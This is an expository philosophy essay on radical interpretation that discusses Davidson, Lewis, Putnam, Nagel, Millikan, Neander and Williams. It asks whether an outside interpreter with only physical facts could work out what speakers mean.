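The interpreter needs evidence that she can collect before she knows what the speaker's words mean. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1974) has her start from the sentences the speaker holds true and the circumstances in which he holds them true. She can notice that he holds a sentence true without knowing what it means.

Whether a speaker holds a sentence true depends on both what the sentence means and what he believes. Suppose a man holds "Gavagai" true when a rabbit is nearby. The sentence may mean that there is a rabbit, and he believes there is one. Or it may mean that there is a fox, and he has mistaken the rabbit for a fox. The interpreter must know what he believes to find out what he means, but she can't learn his beliefs in any detail until she knows what he means.

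In *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, Ellis traces Davidson's solution back to decision theory. A person's choices depend on how likely she thinks various outcomes are and how much she wants them. Frank Ramsey had shown how to separate these two factors by holding one fixed and working out the other. Davidson uses the principle of charity to hold belief fixed, so the interpreter can work out what the speaker's sentences mean.

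Davidson later divided the principle in two, as Ludwig explains. The principle of correspondence requires the interpreter to take the speaker to be largely right about his environment, and the principle of coherence requires her to make him as intelligible a rational agent as the evidence allows. (Some philosophers prefer a rule of making speakers intelligible to a rule of making them right.)

Davidson says that charity in this sense is "forced on us" if we want to understand others at all, so it is not a matter of being kind to the speaker. Until the interpreter has matched many of the speaker's sentences with her own, she has no grounds for saying that he is mistaken rather than that she has mistranslated him. Once the theory works for most of what he says, she can identify particular errors.

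Davidson's example involves two kinds of sailing boat, the ketch and the yawl, which differ in the position of the small mast at the back. A ketch sails past and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have misjudged the position of the mast. But if his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, it is more likely that he uses the word "yawl" differently from you. You reinterpret his word to avoid attributing a strange belief to him, as people do all the time without noticing.

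The visitor is in one way worse off than Davidson's interpreter, who starts out knowing which sentences a speaker holds true. These are already facts about the speaker's mind, even if they leave open what the sentences mean. Byrne asks why Davidson allows the interpreter these facts when he forbids her to start with facts about belief and meaning. The visitor, like Lewis's interpreter, starts with only physical facts, and would have to work out which movements of people's heads and throats express assent. Nothing rules this out, but Davidson doesn't explain how the visitor would do it.

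### Five observations

Suppose that an interpreter is staying with a farmer whose language is new to her. She has learnt to recognise when he sincerely accepts a sentence and when he rejects one. Over a few days she makes these observations:

| What is happening | What the farmer does |
|---|---|
| A goat runs past | He says "Bira kesh" |
| The same goat lies asleep by a wall | He says "Bira nul" and rejects "Bira kesh" |
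| A dog runs past | He says "Odo kesh" |
| A dog runs past a sleeping goat | He says "Odo kesh e bira nul" |
| At dusk, a dog lies asleep at the far side of a field, half hidden by a bush | He says "Bira nul" |

She can learn very little from the first observation alone. "Bira kesh" could mean that a goat is running, that it will soon be milking time, or that the gate is open. Following the principle of charity, she assumes that he has noticed what she has and is right about it. The second observation suggests that "bira" stays the same because the goat does, and that "nul" replaces "kesh" because the goat has stopped running. In the third, "kesh" appears again with a different animal.

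She now has enough for a small theory. "Bira" applies to goats and "odo" to dogs. "Kesh" applies to things that are running and "nul" to things that are lying down. A noun followed by a verb is true if and only if both words apply to the same nearby thing. Two sentences joined by "e" form a true sentence if and only if both are true. These clauses imply that "Odo kesh e bira nul" is true if and only if a dog nearby is running and a goat nearby is lying down, which fits the fourth observation.

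Her clauses also imply that "Odo nul", a sentence she has never heard, should be true when a dog nearby is lying down. When she finds a dog asleep in the yard and says the sentence to the farmer, he agrees. The next day he rejects "Bira nul" when a nearby goat is lying down and chewing with its eyes open. She revises the clause for "nul" from lying down to being asleep, which still fits her earlier results.

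The last observation in the table doesn't fit her theory. The animal is a dog, so the farmer's sentence is false by that theory. She could make his sentence true by changing the theory so that "bira" applies to goats and also to dogs seen at a distance in poor light. Or she could leave the theory alone and say that he has mistaken a dog for a goat.

His next actions help her to decide. He takes a goat's collar off a hook and sets off across the field, but halfway there he stops, says "Odo nul" and comes back. If "bira" applied to distant dogs at dusk, he would have had no reason to take the collar or correct himself. His actions make sense if he thought a goat had got loose. The interpreter can also explain his mistake, because the light was bad and a bush was in the way. Attributing this one false belief to him lets her keep a simpler theory of his language. The case differs from that of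 the yawl because the companion there had a clear view.

Quine's problem remains, because the interpreter could take "bira" to apply to undetached goat parts and "kesh" to parts of running animals, and each whole sentence would still be true in the same circumstances. Davidson accepted that several theories might make equally good sense of a speaker. As Ellis explains, he didn't think that one of them must then be right and the others wrong, since none would leave anything out.

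The interpreter in the example also relied on more than the principle of charity. She saw at once that the farmer was talking about the animals, and she knew what a collar is for.

### Triangulation

A goat is only one of the causes of the farmer's saying "Bira kesh". Light bounces off the goat and forms a pattern on his retina, and nerves carry signals to his brain. Whenever the goat causes him to speak by this route, the pattern does too. We need a reason to say his sentence is about the goat rather than what is happening in his eye.

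Davidson's answer was triangulation. In a 1992 essay that Byrne quotes, he gives the example of a child learning the word "table". We take the child's word to refer to tables because the table causes both the child's response and our own, whereas the pattern on the child's retina has no effect on us. If we draw one line from the child to the cause of his response and another from ourselves to the cause of ours, the lines meet at the table. Davidson thought that triangulation did more than help us discover what the child meant. He held that if a creature had never interacted with another, there would be no fact about whether it was responding to distant objects or to events on its skin.

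Adults can identify a table as what a child is responding to only if they and the child find the same things similar. The child must respond to one table as he did to the last, and the adults must regard the two tables as the same kind of thing and recognise his sounds on the two occasions as the same word. Suppose an adult naturally grouped objects by weight, putting the kitchen table with a large dog and the card table with a sack of flour. She would find no regular connection between "table" and any one of her categories, and she might decide that the child was babbling.

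The visitor could be in this position. She doesn't need to group things as we do by nature, since she might search her record for what goes with the word "table" and find that it is a raised flat surface on which people put things. But many groupings fit the tables she has on record, just as many rules fit the numbers that Wittgenstein's pupil has written so far. She has to share the townspeople's sense of similarity, or have a good theory of it, to choose the grouping that they will extend to the next piece of furniture.

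The visitor does not have to be the second creature herself, since the baker and his customers already respond to one another and to the same tables. But this alone doesn't tell her what they mean. The sun is also a common cause of what they say about a table in daylight, because without it they wouldn't see anything. Davidson's test rules out causes inside each speaker, but the visitor still has to choose between the outside causes by working out which of them the townspeople treat as the same from one occasion to the next.

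Byrne considers Davidson's conclusion extraordinary. As he understands it, if nobody ever overheard him saying "chair", there would be no answer to what he used the word to refer to. Byrne points out that appealing to what a hypothetical listener would have taken him to mean undercuts the argument, which was supposed to show that an actual second creature is needed. Davidson's defenders could say instead that a speaker needs a history of interacting with others but not an audience for every word. This is more plausible, and it makes no difference to the visitor, because the speakers being interpreted have had company all their lives.

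### Why Davidson thought an untranslatable language made no sense

Nothing so far guarantees that an interpreter will succeed. Some philosophers and scientists have suggested that people's ways of organising experience, which Davidson calls conceptual schemes, can differ so much that no translation between them is possible. Davidson observes that defenders of this idea tend to undermine it with their own examples. Benjamin Lee Whorf claimed that the Hopi language contains a metaphysics that cannot be matched with English, and then used English to explain what Hopi sentences mean. Thomas Kuhn used the vocabulary of scientists who came after a scientific revolution to describe how scientists thought before it.

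Davidson identifies a scheme with a language, or with a set of languages that are translatable into one another. Two people have wholly different schemes only if no significant part of either one's language is translatable into the other's. One could simply declare that anything we cannot translate isn't a language. Davidson thinks that this is true, but that it needs an argument. His argument runs roughly as follows:

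1. If there could be a language that we could not translate at all, something other than translatability would have to make it a language.
2. The proposals are that a language organises reality or experience, or that it fits reality or experience.
3. Reality or experience can be organised only if it consists of separate items, and a language that deals with such items would be much like ours.
4. For a theory to fit reality, or all possible experience, is simply for it to be true.
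5. An untranslatable scheme would therefore have to be largely true but not translatable.
6. We do not understand truth, as applied to language, independently of translation.
7. So we cannot make sense of a wholly untranslatable language.

In support of premise 3, Davidson says that someone who organises a closet arranges the things in it. Someone told to organise the closet itself, but not the shoes and shirts, wouldn't know what to do. Similarly, to organise experience is to organise the events we divide it into, such as losing a button or stubbing a toe. A language for these events would have to pick them out much as we do. He adds that a language must in any case deal with knives, railways and mountains as well as sensations.

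Premise 4 is about the idea that a scheme has to fit the evidence of the senses. A theory can fit the evidence we happen to have and still be false. But Davidson thinks that if a theory fits all possible evidence, past, present and future, nothing more is needed for it to be true. Saying that it fits all the evidence therefore adds nothing to saying that it is true.

Davidson relies on Tarski for premise 6. Tarski tested a definition of truth for a language by whether it implied the right T-sentences. When the language is not our own, the sentence on the right of a T-sentence has to translate the one on the left. Davidson regards this test as our best guide to the concept of truth, and he infers that we cannot describe a language as largely true while denying that we could translate it.

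The last of these premises is the most doubtful. Tarski's test applies to definitions of truth that we give in our own language. It does not follow that truths exist only where we can give such a definition. The premise is also hard to combine with Davidson's method of interpretation, in which he dropped Tarski's requirement of translation to explain meaning through truth. His interpreter therefore has to understand what it is to hold a sentence true before she can translate it. Davidson could say that she understands this from her own language and extends it to others as she interprets them. But then she might also suppose that a speaker's sentences were true even if she had failed to interpret them.

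Premise 2 is also open to doubt, because the list leaves out what people do with language. Suppose some creatures exchange long sequences of sounds before they build a bridge, stop work when noise drowns the sounds out, and correct their young for making the wrong ones. We would have reason to think they were talking even if we had not translated a word. Davidson would answer that speakers have finely distinguished beliefs and intentions, and that we can't say what these are without translating their speech. He admits that this connection needs more explanation. It seems possible to know that the creatures are planning something without knowing what they are planning.

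*Davidson on Truth, Meaning, and Conceptual Schemes*, a set of course notes from Georgetown, describes a related objection, that Davidson confuses having reason to believe that a community speaks a language with its speaking one. If we could never have evidence that the creatures were talking, we would have no reason to say that they were, but they might still be talking. Davidson's appeal to Tarski is meant to avoid this objection, since it concerns what we can make sense of rather than what we have evidence for. How well it does so depends on premise 6.

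### When only part of a language fails to translate

Davidson thinks partial failures of translation are intelligible. Another language may have a word with no equivalent in ours, and we can explain what is missing by using the many sentences we can translate. But he denies that such a case could force us to say that others have different concepts rather than different beliefs. If speakers reject a sentence whose translation seems obviously true to us, we can say they disagree with us, or we can change the translation. No evidence or general principle forces us to choose one over the other.

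Davidson also rejects the claim that all speakers share a single conceptual scheme, because if we can't make sense of saying that schemes differ, we can't make sense of saying that they are all the same. His argument therefore doesn't show that the visitor shares our concepts.

Davidson's argument also does not show that the visitor could interpret us. If we put her in the place of Davidson's "we", it follows that whatever she recognises as a language must be translatable into hers. She could accept this and still decide that the sounds in the bakery are not a language. Davidson also says that he will neglect possible asymmetries, in which one side can translate the other but not the reverse. We should expect such asymmetries between people and a visitor who differs from them in so many ways.

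### From Pluto to Saturn to English

One attempt to describe an untranslatable language does not rely on conceptual schemes. Suppose that we can translate Saturnian into English and that Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian. If every translation is perfect, we can translate Plutonian into English by way of Saturnian. But acceptable translations often lose something, and small losses add up over a chain of languages. If each step loses a tenth of the remaining sentences because the next language has no counterparts for them, only about one sentence in eight is left after twenty steps, and almost none are left after enough steps.

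Davidson replies by asking how we would know that the Saturnian is translating Plutonian. He may tell us so, or we may take him to be telling us so, but then we should wonder whether we have translated Saturnian correctly.

This reply has some force when we have only just met the Saturnians, but much less if we have traded with them for a century and their word for "translate" has always proved reliable when they worked between languages we know. Suppose they now tell us, from Plutonian messages alone, which Plutonian ships will arrive and what they will carry, and the ships arrive as described. We would have good evidence that Plutonian is a language and that the Saturnians understand it, although we could not translate it ourselves.

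Davidson could point out that if the Saturnians can tell us what the ships will carry, some Plutonian is translatable into English. That is a fair reply about cargo messages, but the Saturnians might add that they can't give us equivalents for most of what Plutonians say to one another. We would then understand the claim that a largely untranslatable language exists, because we understand the Saturnians who make it. The example doesn't give us a completely untranslatable language, and a chain of this kind probably couldn't, since our evidence about the last language in the chain has to reach us somehow.

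### Nagel's nine-year-olds

Thomas Nagel objected to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, reports that Nagel imagines people whose mental age is permanently nine and who can never understand some truths that we can, for example in mathematics. Nagel then imagines beings who stand to us as we stand to these people, and who might understand things that we could never conceive. Nagel treats Davidson's claim about translation as a linguistic version of the view that whatever exists must be conceivable by us.

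Nagel's example is about conceiving, but it applies directly to translation too. Suppose the nine-year-olds have a language of their own and try to interpret a conversation between two of our mathematicians. They could not translate it, however long they listened, but the mathematicians would still mean something by what they said. If a follower of Davidson among the nine-year-olds concluded that the mathematicians weren't really speaking, he would be wrong.

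He might not draw this conclusion, because he could translate much of what we say about everyday things such as dinner, dogs and the weather, even if he couldn't translate our mathematics. He would also have evidence that the mathematics was meaningful, since the mathematicians could tell him so in words he understood, and he could see that the bridges they designed stayed up. For an example of total failure, Nagel would need superior beings who never talked about anything we could understand. Davidson would then ask why we should call what they were doing talking. Nagel can answer that they could have a language even if we had no reason to call it one, just as we would have a language even if the nine-year-olds had no reason to call it one.

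Edward objects that Nagel explains only why it is natural to reject Davidson's view. Someone who argues against determinism has to do more than explain why people believe in free will. Davidson had a philosophical reason for his claim, his appeal to Tarski, which Nagel does not discuss. This complaint is fair, but it gives Davidson no more support than the appeal to Tarski does.

Edward also offers Davidson a way to accept that some truths are beyond us. A child who knows how to play chess watches a game in which one player resigns. The players tell her that the winner could have forced checkmate in four moves and explain how, using only words she knows, such as "king" and "move". She can't follow the explanation, and tests suggest that she never will. Her language can express every truth about the position, but she can't grasp some of them. Similarly, superior beings might make statements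 that can be translated into our language but that we couldn't understand even in translation.

The chess example works because the child already has all the necessary words, whereas the nine-year-olds lack the words for most of mathematics. Someone could add those words to their language, but it is hard to see in what sense words that none of them could ever learn would belong to it.

Even if we accept the reply, it defends only a claim about languages, not about interpreters. A correct translation of what we say might exist in the nine-year-olds' language even though none of them could find it, check it or understand it if someone else supplied it. If the visitor were in the same position, our language would be translatable into hers, but she still would not know what we meant.

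### What Davidson later said he had argued

Davidson is the main source for the position that an interpreter could in principle understand any speaker, and some of his statements go that far. Byrne quotes his 1986 remark that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's meaning "is all there is to learn", and that the same goes for belief. Ellis notes that Davidson had also written that "All understanding of the speech of another involves radical interpretation."

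Davidson later gave up the second of these claims. His account of the interpreter's method was not meant to describe how people actually understand one another. In a 1994 reply to critics, which Byrne also quotes, he went further, saying that he had "never argued that every language is radically interpretable". He said he had argued only that radical interpretation of natural languages is possible, not that it must be. Byrne takes him to mean that human languages happen, as an empirical matter, to be interpretable in this way. Byrne finds the passage hard to reconcile with the rest of Davidson's work.

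The argument about conceptual schemes can still hold despite this statement, because a language can be translatable without being radically interpretable. Someone who grew up speaking both the language and English might be able to translate it, even if nobody could work it out by observing which sentences its speakers hold true. But an interpreter starting from scratch needs the language to be radically interpretable, which is the stronger property. By 1994 Davidson claimed only that our languages have this property, and he had described only interpreters who could see the passing boat or rabbit for themselves.

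Davidson's main reason for thinking that speakers are interpretable is that language is public. People learn it from one another and use it to communicate, so its meanings can't be hidden from everyone else. Ludwig accepts this but asks whether it shows that someone with as little evidence as the radical interpreter could succeed. Children in the town learn what "rain" means from people who correct them, who have the same senses and find much the same things similar. That makes the word's meaning public among the townspeople, but an observer who has only their movements to go on may still be unable to work it out.

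## The case that physical facts fix meaning for any interpreter

Lewis's interpreter, unlike Davidson's, isn't told which sentences a speaker, Karl, holds true. From the physical facts alone, he has to work out Karl's beliefs and desires as expressed in our language, the same beliefs and desires as expressed in Karl's, and the conditions under which Karl's sentences are true. The interpreter is only a device for asking how the physical facts determine the rest, so it doesn't matter how long he takes. He could try every possible interpretation of Karl and keep those that fit. If the physical facts do determine the rest, a being who had never lived among people might be able to calculate what they mean.

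### Six constraints

To connect the physical facts with belief and meaning, Lewis proposed six principles drawn from common sense.

The principle of charity requires the interpreter to give Karl the beliefs and desires he ought to have, given what has happened to him. It rules out an interpretation on which Karl believes the weather is dry while he stands soaked in the street. It also requires the interpreter to attribute a mistake to Karl if the same evidence would have misled us.

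The rationalization principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for moving as he does. Lewis hoped to state it in terms of decision theory. Karl should choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by how likely he thinks that outcome is. Suppose Karl takes an umbrella. Carrying it has a value of −2 for him whatever the weather, and getting wet has a value of −10. If he thinks rain is 70 per cent likely, going without the umbrella has an expected utility of −7, so it makes sense to take it. If he thinks rain is only 10 per cent likely, going without has an expected utility of −1, and he should leave the umbrella at home. The principle therefore rules out the 10 per cent interpretation, unless getting wet has a value of −30 for him. Going without then has an expected utility of −3, so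 taking the umbrella makes sense again. If the clouds are black, charity helps to exclude this last interpretation, because Karl ought to think rain is likely.

The principle of truthfulness connects these attitudes with language. Lewis's example is "Ionlay!", pig Latin for "Lion!" If the sentence is true when a lion is present, Karl should want to avoid saying it unless a lion is present, believe that one is present when he hears it, and expect the same of the people he talks to. This rules out an interpretation on which "It's raining" means that it is dry, since Karl would keep saying what he believed to be false. The principle of generativity requires the meanings of Karl's sentences to follow from a finite set of rules, preferably simple and uniform ones, so it counts against an interpretation that gives "rain" a different meaning on Tuesdays.

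Under the manifestation principle, Karl's beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say. The interpreter cannot credit him with a firm belief that he would never express, unless Karl has a reason to hide it. Under the triangle principle, Karl's beliefs must be the same whether we state them in his language or in ours. If his "Es regnet" has the same truth condition as our "It's raining", we can't say that he is sure of one and doubts the other.

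Lewis preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, treating his speech as just another bodily movement, and then to assign meanings to his sentences. This order suits the visitor, who could start inferring people's beliefs and desires from how they use umbrellas and doorways before she knows which head movement means yes.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, conceded that he had considered Karl too much in isolation. In one model of pocket calculator, a certain hardware state stores a particular number in a register. If a fault in one machine stops this state from having its usual effects, we still say that the number is in the register, because of what the state does in other calculators of that model. Similarly, what Karl believes depends partly on what brain states like his usually do in creatures of his kind. The visitor's record covers other people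 too, but she has to decide what Karl's kind is. Lewis accepted that if different choices give different results, Karl's attitudes may be indeterminate.

Lewis thus expected some indeterminacy. But he denied that two interpretations could satisfy every constraint perfectly and still disagree about Karl's beliefs, desires or truth conditions. If someone proved that they could, he wrote, this would only show that we had not yet found all the constraints. He called this a credo, and it is more a statement of confidence than an argument.

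### Reshuffling three animals

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that reference is far more indeterminate than Lewis allowed. He relied on the fact that we can reshuffle what all the words of a language refer to without changing the truth value of any sentence. If people talked only about a cat, a dog and a parrot, we could reshuffle their language by putting the dog in place of the cat, the parrot in place of the dog and the cat in place of the parrot.

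| Expression | Ordinary scheme | Reshuffled scheme |
|---|---|---|
| "Felix" | the cat | the dog |
| "Rex" | the dog | the parrot |
| "Polly" | the parrot | the cat |
| "has fur" | the cat and the dog | the dog and the parrot |
| "chases" | the dog, then the cat | the parrot, then the dog |

On the ordinary scheme, "Felix has fur" is true because "Felix" refers to the cat and "has fur" applies to the cat. On the reshuffled scheme, it is true because "Felix" refers to the dog and "has fur" applies to the dog. "Polly has fur" is false on both schemes, since "Polly" refers to the parrot on the first and the cat on the second, and in each case "has fur" does not apply to that animal. "Rex chases Felix" is true on both. "Everything has fur" is false on both, because on each scheme there is one animal "has fur" does not apply to.

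For the general proof, let π be the reshuffle, so that π(cat) = dog. A name that referred to *a* now refers to π(*a*), and a predicate that applied to the members of a set *F* now applies to whatever π puts in their place. Since π never replaces two things with the same thing, π(*a*) is in the new set if and only if *a* was in the old one. So every simple sentence keeps its truth value, as does every sentence built from simple ones with "not", "and" or "every".

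The same trick works for a language about the whole world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of Davidson's, in which "Rome" refers to an area 100 miles south of Rome and "is a city in Italy" applies to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. Davidson thought this no more worrying than having both a Fahrenheit and a centigrade scale. Putnam drew a more drastic conclusion, which Lewis reconstructs in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984). If the only constraint on reference is that our theory of the world be true, almost any world with enough things in it can make almost any consistent theory true. An ideally well-confirmed theory could then hardly be false.

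One objection is that "Felix" refers to the cat because the cat, and not the dog, causes people to say it. Putnam replied that this is just more theory. We can add "Names refer to what causes us to use them" to our other sentences, but we can then reshuffle what "causes" and "refer" stand for, along with our other words. Lewis answered that a constraint on reference applies to the interpretation itself. If reference has to follow causal links, an interpretation that ignores them is wrong, even if it makes the sentence about causes true.

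In *Lewis on Intentionality*, Stalnaker (2004) finds this answer wholly persuasive. He points out that the theorist states the constraint, and the speakers need not believe it. The visitor would be such a theorist, and the constraint would apply to the townspeople's words even if none of them had heard of it.

### Why some things are easier to refer to

Lewis adopted Gary Merrill's suggestion that some things are better candidates for reference than others because of what they are like, and he took this, rather than causation, to be the missing constraint. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he gives the example of a cat named Bruce. Where Bruce ends, the density and chemical make-up of matter change abruptly. A cat-shaped portion of miscellaneous matter follows a few steps behind him, but it has no such boundary, so Bruce is much easier to refer to. Similarly, other things being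 equal, it is better to interpret a word as applying to blue things than to grue things.

Lewis holds that naturalness comes in degrees. The most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and other properties are more natural the shorter their definitions in those terms. The definitions of "cat" and "puddle" would be long, but those of most reshuffled classes would be far longer. If we extended our reshuffle to the whole world, "has fur" might apply to a parrot, a lamp-post and part of a cloud, which have nothing in common that a short definition could capture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* reports Theodore Sider's worry that properties such as being green and being grue might both have only infinite definitions in physical terms. Length of definition would then not explain why green is more natural than grue.

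Naturalness is also only one consideration among several. The correct interpretation strikes the best balance between picking natural things and making people's theories true. "Grue", for example, refers to grue things because no other interpretation fits what philosophers say about it. Lewis allows in a footnote that rabbit-stages and undetached rabbit parts seem only a little less natural than rabbits, if at all. His constraint therefore excludes the lamp-post but may not help Quine's translators choose between rabbits, rabbit-stages and undetached rabbit parts.

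Stalnaker doubts that the solution carries over from language to thought. It determines which properties to assign to predicates, but Lewis wanted to interpret thought first, without assuming that thoughts consist of anything like predicates. Lewis believed that an analogous constraint would work for thought, but Stalnaker does not see how to state it without treating thought as a kind of inner language.

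### The frog and the fly

Lewis interprets a whole person at once. Other philosophers have tried to explain the content of a single state, often starting with an animal much simpler than Karl. A frog shoots out its tongue when a fly passes, and also when someone tosses a small lead pellet past it. Each time, some state of the frog's brain triggers the tongue. A theory of content should specify what this state is about and whether a frog that swallows lead has made a mistake.

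The simplest causal theory is that a state is about whatever causes it. But pellets cause the frog's state too, so on this theory the state is about flies or pellets, and the frog is never wrong. Jerry Fodor tried to allow for error by comparing how the causes depend on one another. Someone who sees a horse on a dark night may think "cow". Horses can cause this thought only because cows do, but cows would still cause it if horses never did. Fodor concluded that the thought is about cows, and that applying it to a horse is an error.

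Fodor's condition has a less expected result for the frog, whose state turns out to be about small dark moving things, so that a frog that swallows a pellet has represented it correctly. Flies trigger the frog's tongue only because they are small, dark and moving. If small dark moving things stopped triggering it, flies would stop too, but if flies stopped triggering it because they had all turned white, pellets might still do so. The condition might even imply that the state is about the pattern on the frog's retina, since things outside the frog trigger the state only by way of such patterns. A defender can reply that no single pattern is responsible, because a fly produces a different one from every angle.

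Ruth Millikan appealed to biological function instead. A heart has the function of pumping blood because past hearts that pumped blood helped their owners survive. According to Millikan, the frog's state is about whatever had to be present for the mechanisms that use the state to do their job. The tongue and stomach fed the frog's ancestors only when there was food in front of them, so the state is about frog food, and the frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a pellet.

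But in the ancestors' pond, flies, frog food and small dark moving things were nearly always the same things, so natural selection could not favour frogs that detected one over frogs that detected another. A theory of function therefore needs another way to choose between them. Karen Neander focuses on the system that produces the state rather than the mechanisms that use it. As Pautz explains in *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, she holds that a sensory state represents whatever it has the function of responding to. For the frog, that is small dark moving things, because its visual system picks these out. Millikan and Neander could agree on every fact about frogs and their history and still disagree about what the frog represents. To settle that question, a visitor with a complete record of the pond would also have to know which of them had the right theory.

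### Williams on Sally and the rock

*The Metaphysics of Representation* (Williams 2020) combines biological functions with Lewis's method. Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, calls the book the leading edge of the attempt to naturalise intentionality. The book's main example is Sally, whom we can first imagine without a language. Functions of the kind Neander describes fix what Sally's senses represent and which movements she decides to make. Her beliefs and desires are then whichever ones make her most rational, given what she perceives and how she is disposed to act.

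Pautz illustrates this with an example in which an enemy throws a rock at Sally and she steps aside. We would say she believed that the rock was coming towards her and wanted it to miss. She would also have had a reason to step aside if she believed that it was flying away, wanted it to hit her, and thought that stepping aside would magically make it turn round. Both interpretations make Sally consistent and her action a suitable means to her ends. To exclude the second, Williams also requires the correct interpretation to give her, as far as possible, beliefs and desires that she has good reason to have. She has good reason to believe that the rock is approaching, because she can see it, and no reason to want it to hit her.

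When Sally later invents a language, conventions connect the sentences she utters with her beliefs. The correct theory of her language is the simplest one that fits these connections and covers the sentences she never utters. Lewis measured simplicity by the length of a definition in terms of fundamental physical properties, but Williams measures it by the length of a description in Sally's own language of thought, a sentence-like code in her brain. Pautz objects that a speaker might have no such code.

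Pautz also asks why, if belief comes before language, some beliefs seem to require language. It is hard to see what Sally could do without words to show that she believes a heap contains exactly 6,483,074 grains of sand. Williams can reply that her behaviour includes making certain noises, which such a belief also has to make sense of. Pautz doubts that this is enough, since noises described only as noises don't obviously help to fix a belief about sand.

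Williams also requires a believer to have separate internal states for separate beliefs. He wants to exclude Blockhead, an imaginary robot that responds just as a person would but finds each response in a giant table. Pautz points out that this requirement would also exclude a conscious creature whose neural network didn't divide up in this way. The visitor could learn from her record how a speaker worked inside, but she would also need to know which kinds of inner organisation were compatible with having beliefs.

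### Whether the constraints can do the work

In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson set two tests for any theory of this kind. It must rule out every possible case where the physical facts are the same but the contents differ, and it must do so without assuming any facts about content. They think the best hope of passing both tests is a theorem by Ethan Bolker, which shows that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, one can deduce degrees of belief and desire that would account for those preferences.

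They argue that each existing theorem fails because it leaves the correct interpretation open, does not apply to ordinary people, or relies on information that the interpreter cannot have. The last problem arises because a preference for tea over coffee already has content, which Karl's movements alone do not settle. If his hand moves to the cup on the left, he may prefer tea, or the nearer cup, or the blue one. The visitor could look in her record for occasions when the cups were swapped, but she would still have to decide which differences between them mattered to him.

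In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott defends Lewis and thinks that critics often misunderstand how he used decision theory. Lewis knew that real people often violate its axioms, and he required only that they be near enough to rational. This helps his account fit ordinary people, but the looser the standard of rationality, the more interpretations will meet it.

Hattiangadi (2014) raises a further problem about combining the constraints, the subject of her later *Radical Interpretation and The Aggregation Problem* (2020). Suppose three interpretations remain. From best to worst, they rank A, B, C on charity; B, C, A on rationalization; and C, A, B on generativity. A then beats B on two of the three constraints, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so counting constraints produces no winner. More generally, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining several rankings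 into one can satisfy a short list of modest conditions, including that A should come above B if every ranking puts it there and that no single ranking should always decide the result.

Arrow's theorem applies to methods that use only how each constraint ranks the interpretations. If we could also measure how much better one interpretation is than another on each constraint, and compare charity with simplicity on a common scale, we could add up the scores. Hattiangadi considers several ways of avoiding the theorem and argues that none of them makes sense for radical interpretation. Lewis needs one of them to work, because he says the correct interpretation strikes the best balance but doesn't say how to weigh charity against simplicity. He could accept that no single interpretation is correct when the best candidates are close. This would be a minor problem if such cases were rare, but he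 gives no reason to think they are.

### What the visitor could calculate

If one of these theories is true and the visitor knows which, she could work out what the woman in the bakery meant. She would look in her record for a state that rain usually produces in the townspeople and that, together with their other states, usually leads them to open umbrellas and bring in the washing. The theory would identify this state as the belief that it is raining. She would then find the sentence that people tend to say when they have this belief and that tends to give their hearers the same belief. She would not need to have been out in the rain herself. But assuming that she knows the true theory is a large assumption, since philosophers who have lived among speakers all their lives do not agree on one.

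The visitor would also have to know what counts as rational by human standards, because Lewis's principle of charity relies on them. Lewis imagined someone objecting that what Karl ought to believe and desire is only our opinion, and replied, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" The visitor could give the same reply to defend relying on her own opinions. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that three people with different desires, beliefs and evidence would each interpret the same person charitably and reach different results. Adrian Piper, in *The Belief-Desire Model of Motivation*, asks whether we ever understand other people on their own terms or always impose ours. A visitor who saw nothing bad about injury could still reject the idea that Sally believed in magic, but she would not object to the idea that Sally wanted to be hit by the rock.

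The visitor might use the townspeople's standards instead. On Lewis's view, these belong to a common-sense theory that the townspeople all know, at least tacitly, so their brains must contain it in some form. But she would have to interpret the townspeople before she could read the theory from her record. She might avoid this circularity by guessing at the theory and revising her guess, or by starting from her own beliefs and desires, which Dennett thinks she must already recognise. On Williams's theory, the standards need not be human, because they concern what Sally really has reason to believe and want, but Williams does not explain such reasons in physical terms. Pautz suggests that the experience of pain itself may be what makes it reasonable to avoid pain, and the visitor may never have had that experience.

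Naturalness depends less on human standards. If Lewis is right, physicists discover which properties are most natural, and the visitor's physics may be better than ours. But she would still have to weigh naturalness against making the townspeople's theories true, and Lewis admits that it is vague how much each should count. She might weigh them differently than we do, and so translate some words differently.

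Even if the visitor calculates correctly, she might not understand the result. Elliott explains that, for Lewis, contents index mental states much as numbers index temperatures. We assign numbers to temperatures because the relations among the numbers match the relations among the temperatures, not because temperatures represent numbers. If contents are like this, someone who has correctly placed a state in its network of causes and effects has left nothing out. But to index temperatures with numbers, one must already understand numbers. Similarly, to say what Karl believes, the visitor needs a sentence of her own with the same truth condition as his belief, and the triangle principle assumes that she has one.

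For "It's raining" she probably does, since she can talk about water falling from clouds. For "That was cruel" she may have only an immensely long description of the arrangements of particles in which the sentence is true. This description might let her apply "cruel" correctly in every case, including the practical joke and the cat with the mouse. Yet she might have no idea what these cases had in common, and if asked why the joke was cruel, she could answer only by describing particles.

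## The case that meaning cannot be explained in other terms

Lewis and Williams tried to state in non-intentional terms what it is for Karl or Sally to believe something. Non-reductionists think that nobody could do this, even with the visitor's whole record. Even if they are right, it would take a further argument to show that someone who has only the record could never find out what the townspeople mean.

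### Brentano's thesis

In 1874 the philosopher Franz Brentano claimed that every mental phenomenon is directed at an object and that no physical phenomenon is. In the 1950s the philosopher Roderick Chisholm restated this as a thesis about language. He held that we need intentional sentences to describe what people think, but not to describe anything that isn't psychological. By one of his tests, a sentence is intentional if it leaves open whether the thing it mentions exists. For example, "He is looking for a walnut tree" can be true whether or not there is a walnut tree, but "He is sitting under a walnut tree" can be true only if there is one.

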